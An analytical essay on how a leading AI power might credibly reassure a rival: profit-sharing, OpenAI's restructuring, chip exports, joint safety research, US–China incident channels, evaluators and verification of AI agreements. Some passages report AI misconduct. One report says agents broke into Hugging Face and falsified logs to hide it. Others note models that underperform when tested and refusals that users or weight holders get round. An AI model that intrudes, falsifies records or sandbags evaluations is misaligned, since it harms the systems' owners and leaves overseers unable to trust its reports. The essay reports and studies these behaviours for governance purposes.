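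Courts might also be reluctant to make the company pay exactly what it promised. A law student's analysis, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, recommends that the contract name specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise, as the main remedy. It also suggests promising a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something the beneficiary could not buy elsewhere. If the company issued the shares when it signed, the beneficiary would not have to sue for them after the windfall.

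Even a perfect contract binds only the company. Its government could still forbid payments to a hostile country, take over the company or tax the windfall before it is shared. O'Keefe and colleagues think taxation might be better than a private clause, and would allow the clause to release the company when its taxes and donations together exceed a reasonable limit. This would protect the company from paying twice, but it would also let Congress cancel the foreign share by taxing the profits and spending them at home.

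Voters might well prefer that. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded this target in 2023. Payments to a military rival would be harder to defend than aid to the poor.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall clause. In 2019 it created a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to give away profits above a threshold.

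OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) values the shares at about $130 billion and says the foundation will get more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* valued the whole company at $500 billion, so the foundation's stake was about 26 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27 per cent was worth about $135 billion, which implies the same total.

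Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues that the nonprofit remains in charge and now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. OpenAI's *Our structure* says all shareholders will benefit proportionally if the company's value rises. The nonprofit also set aside $25 billion for medical research and societal resilience to AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. But Maginative's headline put the nonprofit's "control" in quotation marks and highlighted investors' unlimited returns. In April 2025, former employees had joined an open letter opposing an earlier version of the plan, partly because the nonprofit would lose its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

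Both sides have a point, because the better arrangement depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If total returns were $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If they were $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion from the stake. The stake would be worth more only if total returns were below about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI therefore gave up part of the nonprofit's claim on a windfall for a larger share of smaller returns, although the extra shares could make up some of the difference.

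OpenAI had an immediate reason to restructure. eWeek reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could otherwise have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI gave up its promise about extreme profits before making any profit, much as Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause before a pause had been needed.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and won concessions. The cap was supposed to benefit all of humanity, but no foreign government had a comparable right to object. Microsoft could bargain, and it secured its stake and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. A rival government would want terms closer to Microsoft's than to the public's.

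### Why credible offers are small or dangerous

If the leader promises to pay later, it can change its mind once it no longer needs the rival's cooperation. In the earlier example, a guaranteed share of about 39 per cent of the prize in every later period prevents the war. Suppose instead that the rival thinks the leader will pay forever with probability *q* and otherwise will never pay. The promised share multiplied by *q* then has to reach 39 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, the leader has to promise about 78 per cent of the prize. If *q* is below about 39 per cent, even a promise of the whole prize is not enough.

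Money paid today avoids this problem, but the leader doesn't yet have the wealth that makes the rival afraid. The OpenAI Foundation's entire stake was worth less than 1 per cent of China's annual output. Paying the rival today also doesn't stop the leader from making new demands once it has the advantage.

Technology transfers are credible because the rival keeps what it receives, but they reduce the leader's advantage. In the example, the rival will refrain from war today only if its position in the next period is worth about 3.9 out of a possible 10. If shared technology raised its chance of winning a war from 5 to 25 per cent, it could expect 2 from fighting. Its own strength would then secure about half of what it needs, and the leader's promises would have to cover the rest. To do without promises, the leader would have to raise the rival's chance to about 44 per cent, which would leave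 the leader very little of its advantage.

Sharing both technology and money therefore requires less trust from the rival than sharing money alone, and the leader gives up less power than if it shared only technology. But the leader also has to consider how the rival would use the technology. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which narrowing the gap encourages the weaker state to enter a race it would otherwise have thought hopeless. The leader will be most reluctant to share when AI matters most to military power, which is also when the rival most needs reassurance.

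### What the nuclear bargains achieved

States have tried something similar with nuclear technology. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to many countries. These benefits were credible because a country kept the reactor and the knowledge even if its relations with Washington worsened. But they also transferred power to the countries that received them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using American heavy water.

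Ongoing supplies were less secure. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred nuclear fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and France later took over the supply. India's test had given the United States a reason, but the episode shows how a legislature can undo an earlier government's long-term promise.

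China has faced this problem before. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help it build nuclear weapons and to provide a sample bomb, but withdrew the offer in June 1959, before delivering the bomb. China kept the equipment and training it had already received and tested its own bomb in 1964, under a project named 596 after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. Chinese officials considering an American offer of future technology would have good reason to ask what they could keep if the United States withdrew it.

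The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, set out a broader bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The bargain has lasted, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But all five recognised powers still have theirs, and Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has become more contentious.

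The treaty is weak evidence that benefits could reassure China. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept their weapons, so neither had to accept second place in exchange for reactors. Many of the states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, had an American promise of nuclear protection. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. For these governments, peaceful technology did not outweigh the military value of a bomb.

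Newer proposals apply the same idea to AI. Dennis and colleagues describe an American-led alliance whose members would share benefits, develop AI safely and keep the most dangerous models from outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such schemes could attract countries with little AI of their own. But if China stayed outside, it would face a larger group of states working to keep the technology from it.

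### Whether money answers a fear for survival

Money can compensate a country that expects to become relatively poorer. It does much less for a government that expects to lose its independence, since a leading power able to dominate its rival could also take the money back. Making the payments conditional doesn't solve this, because the leading power can stop paying if the rival misbehaves, but the rival has nothing comparable to withhold in return.

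The case for sharing profits is stronger if nuclear weapons continue to protect the rival, as Fearon expects in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. China would then have less reason to fear for its survival and would care more about wealth, influence and disputes such as the one over Taiwan. A share of AI's profits could ease its concern about wealth and perhaps some of its concern about influence. It might also help Chinese leaders explain to their public why they had accepted second place. Money is therefore most useful when the leader is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. If the leader is close to gaining one, the rival has more use for defensive technology, or for stakes that the leader's government cannot seize.

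### Chip exports as a contrary signal

American policy on advanced chips makes any offer to share harder to believe. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, with help from allies including Japan and the Netherlands. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, and sales stopped. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said China could buy the more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a policy of reviewing such sales case by case.

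Chinese officials could easily conclude from the restrictions that Washington wants to keep China behind, and from the reversals that China's access to chips depends on one president's view of a deal. They were also suspicious of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, and the authorities later discouraged companies from buying it. A leader that offered hardware with built-in controls, as some benefit-sharing plans suggest, would meet the same suspicion.

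The chip restrictions give the United States something to offer, since it can lift them quickly and China can see immediately whether the chips arrive. But a rival may not be very grateful for permission to buy chips it could have bought if the restrictions didn't exist. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could even impose new controls to trade them away later.

Selling more chips would also carry a security risk for the leader, because China could use them to train military AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends ensuring that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. It also advises the United States to study how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI first, and to prepare to steal the technology if China does. These recommendations are not government policy, and the report also favours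 diplomatic channels with China. But a government that followed all this advice could offer China little beyond money and services that it could later withdraw.

The United States could start more modestly by deciding which chips China may buy and keeping to that decision for several years, through at least one change of president. This would transfer some power to China, but the United States could limit how much by its choice of chips. It would also give Chinese officials a record of American conduct to judge before they had to rely on a larger promise.

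## Joint safety research and openness about progress

A leader might share research on AI safety more willingly than chips or money, because it too would suffer if a rival's AI went out of control. But a rival fears both that the leader may lose control of a powerful system, which could then harm everyone, and that the leader may keep control and use the system to dominate others. Safety research reduces the first danger but does little about the second, because a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would also want an AI that obeyed it.

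Safety research could even increase the rival's fear of domination. Suppose the leader will gain a decisive advantage unless the rival attacks, and that an attack would succeed. The rival would lose 20 by attacking, and 100 if the leader either lost control of its AI or dominated the rival. It sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader loses control, and an even chance that a leader which kept control would go on to dominate. By waiting, the rival expects to lose 30 from loss of control and 35 from domination, or 65 in all. If joint research cuts the chance of loss of control to 5 per cent, the expected loss from it falls to 5, but the expected loss from domination rises to 47.5, because the leader is more likely to end up with an AI it can use. The total falls to 52.5, which is still more than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking, so it attacks anyway.

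The result changes if the rival sees only a 10 per cent chance that a leader in control would dominate it. Joint safety research then cuts the rival's expected loss from waiting from 37 to 14.5, which is less than its loss from attacking. Such research can therefore prevent a war when the rival mainly fears an accident. The rival learns little about the leader's type from it, however, because restrained and aggressive leaders both have reason to take part.

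### What rivals can study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety research can go wrong. It may make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. Safety and capability are often hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful.

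They then compare four kinds of joint work.

| Area | What rivals could do together | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to prove how much computing power a project used, or that an audit is accurate | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's equipment and security, and a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting model weights | Little leaks, but governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
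| Infrastructure | Build testing software or a shared computing cluster | A partner may tamper with the cluster or use it for dangerous projects |
| Evaluations | Write benchmarks and test models jointly | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also improve it, and some tests require secret knowledge |

Joint evaluations can be more dangerous than they look, because they can reveal ways to make AI more capable. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A joint test of whether AI could attack a country's power grid would be worse, because the testers might need to know how the grid works. Joint tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

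Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. They assess each area's risks but leave its specific benefits to later research, so their ranking does not show which kind of work would reassure a rival most. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing, so it is also weak evidence of good intentions. A shared computing cluster is riskier, but each partner could more easily see what the others were doing on it.

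American and Chinese researchers already work together a great deal. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most American safety research has no foreign co-authors. Ordinary cooperation has also advanced the technology. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced a neural network design that greatly improved what AI could do.

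Scientists have agreed fairly easily on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It grouped the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. A second meeting in May 2026 added a fourth group, preparing society for failures and misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

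They argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge would help every party "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is more convincing for some of their priorities than for others. Both powers would benefit, without revealing much about their best models, if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened orders for dangerous sequences or if operators of critical infrastructure fixed software flaws faster. But the list also includes harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and studies of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues consider these evaluations sensitive. The contributors were mostly scientists and company staff, and their agreement does not commit any government.

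### Nuclear locks and laboratory exchanges

Nuclear rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. It could also explain these early devices without revealing how its weapons worked.

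A lock reduces the chance that a rogue officer will fire a weapon without making the government less likely to order its use. The two powers therefore reduced a danger they shared while continuing to aim thousands of weapons at each other. AI safety methods are often harder to share in this way, because researchers may have to work closely with a model to show that a method works.

American and Soviet scientists worked together more closely in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out ways of checking compliance with a treaty. They built on these contacts after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore visited their counterparts in the closed Russian cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. Joint experiments with powerful magnetic fields followed in 1993. From 1994 American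 laboratories helped Russian ones install fences, sensors and accounting systems to stop the theft of plutonium and enriched uranium. In December 1994 an agreement between the two governments allowed them to exchange unclassified information on keeping warheads safe and secure.

The exchanges produced considerable trust among the people involved. Russian officials let American teams into places that few foreigners had ever seen, including naval storage sites, and some of the scientists stayed friends for decades. But this trust did not extend to the two governments. Russia stopped most of the joint security work at the end of 2014, after it had seized Crimea and the United States had imposed sanctions.

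Conditions in the 1990s were also unusually favourable. Russia's laboratories could barely pay their staff, and Washington feared that thieves would sell nuclear material or that unpaid scientists would go to work for other countries. Russia was far weaker than the United States, but it kept its nuclear weapons, so it could cooperate without depending on American goodwill. China has well-funded laboratories and needs American help less than Russia did. If it feared that AI would neutralise its nuclear forces, it would also have more to lose by letting Americans into its laboratories.

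### When openness helps

Openness about the leader's progress is a separate offer from joint research, and it is relevant to both fears. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for it in the second chapter of the RAND volume she wrote with colleagues. She says the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and may assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks other countries would have less time and less reason to miscalculate if AGI came sooner and they could watch it coming.

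Kreps has in mind signs of progress that outsiders can observe, such as test results and the amount of computing power a project uses. She doesn't ask developers to publish their code. She also expects AGI to help by letting governments simulate how a sanction or blockade might escalate. A rival that feared domination might not trust forecasts from the leader's system, but Kreps proposes that countries build their own systems and agree only on common methods.

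Her argument works well when the truth is reassuring. If Fearon is right that AI will not defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that could see this would have little reason to attack. But openness can confirm that the leader is about to pull far ahead. In Powell's model, war results from a large shift in power that both sides foresee.

Whether openness makes peace more likely depends on how frightened the rival already is. Suppose again that the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it attacked, and that it sees an even chance that a leader with a decisive advantage would abuse it. Setting accidents aside, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of such an advantage above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, it waits. If the leader then revealed everything, and the rival's estimate had been sound, there would be a 30 per cent chance that what the rival learned would make it attack. At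 60 per cent, the rival would attack without further evidence, so full openness would give peace a 40 per cent chance.

If a leader disclosed its progress only when the news was good, its rivals would soon treat silence as bad news. A company that published its test results for years and stopped just as its models improved could cause more alarm than one that had never published any. The leader would do better to make disclosure routine while its lead is still small, and accept that it can't easily stop later.

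The other half of Kreps's argument, that faster progress would be safer, is less persuasive. In the earlier worked example, the rival accepted a decline spread over nine steps but went to war when the same decline came in one. Speed also makes accidents more likely. In the volume's next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that outside testing before a model's release now takes between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He expects competition to make them cut more corners. A faster race might shorten the period of uncertainty while increasing the danger from both of the rival's fears.

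### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The first formal American–Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

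In 2026 the US and Chinese governments were alarmed by Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and began to discuss an emergency channel. Their negotiators met in New York on 20 September. Afterwards, Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which presented the meeting as part of the two countries' trade talks. Including AI in trade talks makes it easy for Beijing to bring up export controls again.

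After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments published nearly identical accounts of the planned talks and incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the White House announcement nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions joint research or access to laboratories. In November, Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would come close to the work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals.

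An incident channel could reassure a rival that an AI attack was accidental. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests the channel might cover an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If American agents shut down a hospital in China, Beijing could think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning might prevent retaliation.

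But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. A government telling the truth would therefore have to supply evidence, perhaps including the agents' records, which might reveal how capable its systems were. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The two governments would also need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, and would have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about.

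They had announced few of these details by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dated the next round to 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 24 November. Trump and Xi reached an understanding about human control of military AI on 19 November, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks.

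Both governments continued to compete while they arranged the dialogue. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) quotes the ministry's reply that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted help avoiding accidents but still intended to stay ahead.

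### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could give earlier warning than an incident channel, because they can examine a model before anything goes wrong. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this commitment.

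These pledges concern independent third parties and give rival governments no right of access. China would learn only what the evaluators published or what the companies and the American government chose to pass on. It might doubt even that, especially if the evaluators were Americans who depended on the companies for access. A team that included experts from a country both sides trust, such as Singapore, would be more convincing, but Washington would have to let foreigners examine systems it regards as vital to its security.

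Even an evaluator everyone trusted would find it easier to confirm a frightening capability than to rule one out. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it can. Evaluators who see a model break into a well-defended network know that it can, but if it fails, they can't be sure that it would also fail outside the test.

Evaluators also mostly measure what a system can do, while rivals who fear domination worry about what its owners will do with it. Evaluators could help with that fear if they could establish how the model responds to orders. Delaney proposes an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This would reassure a rival only if someone the rival trusted could test the AI and later confirm that the leader had not replaced it with a more obedient one.

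## Restraint that rivals can check

A rival needs less trust if it can check for itself whether the leader is keeping a promise. The leader could limit what it builds, for instance by capping the computing power used to train any one model. It could make AI systems that refuse to help it attack or coerce other countries, whoever gives the order. It could also design weapons that cannot strike first.

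The rival would need to look for different evidence for each of these. Training a large model takes buildings, chips and electricity, all of which leave traces. Whether a model will obey an order becomes clear only when somebody tests it. A weapon's limits may depend on software that its owner can rewrite.

### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make dominating other countries very difficult or impossible, even for a leader that would otherwise have a decisive advantage. Such a guarantee removes the leader's option of breaking its promise and accepting a penalty, so a rival that believed in the guarantee would not need to know how much the leader values domination or who will win its next election.

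For AI, such a guarantee could cover either what systems can do or what they will do. The leader might ensure that its models cannot design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run highly effective foreign influence campaigns. Developers would have to find and remove these abilities, because they tend to appear as a model becomes more capable overall. Alternatively, the models could keep the abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their operator asks.

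Patell and Guest describe four difficulties. One is that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users have often found ways around the refusals trained into them. A government could do this even more easily than an ordinary user, because anyone with a model's weights can undo that training for little money. The leader would therefore have to show both that the model refuses when tested and that nobody has altered it since.

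The leader would also have to prove that it has no secret system without these restrictions. A rival can confirm that a data centre exists by looking at it, but no single observation can rule out another one elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of checking any agreement on AI.

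A third difficulty is that a model might refuse to plan an attack but still help develop better batteries, sensors and materials, which the leader's armed forces could build into weapons without the model's help. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep its AI out of much ordinary science and engineering, and so give up many of the benefits that made the technology worth developing.

Finally, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A guarantee about one model is of little use if the leader can train a better one without it. Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each system helps to build the next only if the next carries the same guarantee. Each step would have to work almost perfectly. If the guarantee had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each step, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. The chain would also be dangerous because it would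 deliberately make it harder for developers to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

### Rules that AI systems follow

AI companies already publish documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they intend their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. Developers would then train the systems to comply, as they do with other rules.

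*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes something similar, in which AI agents carry out their users' instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. The United Nations Charter could be one such treaty. If armed forces came to depend on these agents for planning and cyber operations, and a president ordered an illegal attack, much of the workforce might be AI agents that refused to take part.

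But the Charter allows force in self-defence, so the system would have to judge whether its own country was under attack. It would depend on its operator for most of the evidence, and an operator who wanted to attack could supply false reports. The operator could also divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks and give them to separate copies of the system. The disagreement over whether China's sovereignty covers Taiwan would also come up again, because an AI ordered to help defend the island would have to either help or refuse.

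Even a rule that the leader could remove might somewhat reassure rivals if removing it was slow and conspicuous. Patell and Guest suggest that the American government could audit any removal, let very few people use versions without the rule, and change the specification only through a public process. More people could then object or leak. Spending money to make models follow their specifications would reassure rivals much less, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

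### Weapons that cannot strike first

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1987 that new technology might allow weapons that work only in defence, which he called active shields. Sensors and software would unlock such a weapon only after detecting an enemy attack. Unlike the locks on nuclear weapons, these locks would have to restrain the government as well as rogue officers.

Patell and Guest say that for this to work, a rival would need to know that the weapon had these limits, that its owner could not remove them, and that the owner was not building replacements without them. They add that active shields would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, or the leader could still attack with its other weapons.

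The software would also have to be hard to fool. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would therefore have a reason to argue for a test for attacks it secretly knew how to cheat.

Patell and Guest think simpler limits would be easier to agree on. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which would require only data on its own location. The United States would be very unlikely to accept this limit on its nuclear deterrent, because a missile that could never enter China's airspace would be useless for retaliating against China. It might accept such a limit on a new type of drone.

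A purely defensive weapon can also frighten a rival. If the rival believed the leader had the perfect missile shield that Fearon thinks unlikely, the shield's own harmlessness would not reassure it, because the leader could attack with its other forces. Active shields would reassure best if they protected the leader's territory against invasion or drones and left the rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

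Weapons are also the hardest case for inspectors. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and only to a limited extent even after five years of serious effort. The devices are mobile, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep their workings secret.

### What a rival would have to check

Better verification can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped lead to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, gives the most detailed plan for AI. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Chips are good to count because they are bulkier than data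 or algorithms, which fit on a small drive, and have fewer other uses than electricity.

The leader would start by declaring its large collections of chips and what it does with them, preferably using technology that keeps the details secret. The rival, or an organisation acting for it, would then check four claims.

| Claim | How the leader could cheat | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as described | Invent a harmless training run to cover for a forbidden one | Rerunning random parts of the work, or records that the chips sign |
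| The declared models follow the rules | Declare a forbidden model and hope nobody notices the breach | Tests on computers that both sides trust |
| Known data centres do no other large-scale work | Run a secret project alongside the declared ones | Power use or data traffic that the declared work cannot explain |
| No large data centres or collections of chips are hidden | Build underground, or spread chips over many small sites | Tracking chips from the factory, informers and intelligence |

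A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If the first three would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time, but the search for hidden chips only 60 per cent, a careful cheater would hide chips, and the whole system would catch it about 60 per cent of the time. Improving the other checks would achieve little until the search improved.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips, and two more use separate devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each layer had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, two layers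 together would catch it 84 per cent of the time and three would catch it 94 per cent. In practice the failures would be partly linked, because a government that could keep its staff from informing on it could probably also teach them to lie in interviews.

### What exists and what would take years

The layers that rely on people need no new technology, so states could start using them soonest. Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. It would need even fewer people if AI took over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could also train AI systems that do research to report violations, though humans could remove that training.

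AI chips already have some of the necessary security features. They can ensure that only approved software runs, and can process encrypted data without revealing it to the chip's owner. The UK AI Security Institute used features like these in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test an AI model's safety without exposing confidential information. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

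Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. But reliable monitoring might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Companies would have to redesign some of their most advanced networking equipment to record all the data that passes between chips. Researchers also need better ways to tell from such measurements exactly what a chip has been doing.

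Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules on the work done in data centres, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that training can be spread over many small sites, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They consider agreements to pool resources for a shared project much easier, because states could verify those today.

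Both reports mostly describe designs that nobody has yet tested against a hostile government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that governments had to build many tools to control nuclear weapons, and argues that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without exposing secrets. But a rival may have to decide whether to attack before these tools are ready.

### Hardware that enforces a promise

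Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let chips prove that the leader was keeping a promise and also stop it from breaking one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case containing an AI chip and a second processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can count the chip's computations and sign the total with a secret key. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their counts to show that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.

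The case would erase the key if someone tried to open it, so that nobody could use the chip to sign false statements. It could also destroy the chip. Both governments could examine the published design and take apart a sample of the finished devices to check that the manufacturer had followed it.

The processor could also block forbidden work. For example, it might stop the chip from running unless a software update arrived every few months. If each update needed the approval of several governments, the leader could not change the rules alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that the technology's most distinctive advantages lie in international governance.

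It could also make an offer to share AI more credible. The leader could put a model on sealed chips in the rival's territory, where the rival could use it privately but not copy or change it. In one version, the leader could not withdraw access later, whereas it could cut off access to a model offered over the internet.

Petrie and colleagues expect that making the cases secure enough and developing sophisticated checks could take several years. Even then, the processor could not always detect a user's purpose. Searching a foreign computer network for flaws looks much the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

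A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without the processor. In a simple model that Petrie and colleagues report, states would prefer to stay if leaving gave them at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that followed, that race had at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning were worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

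On these figures, if staying is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1. But a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning, rather than 75, would leave, because leaving would be worth about 1.28. The hardware would therefore restrain a leader best while its rivals could still catch up. After that, it would delay a breach and give warning of it, because the leader would need time to replace its chips.

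### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspection can endanger the country that allows it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states need enough monitoring to be sure others are complying, but not so much that it threatens the security of the state being inspected. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, two rivals cannot reach an agreement even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

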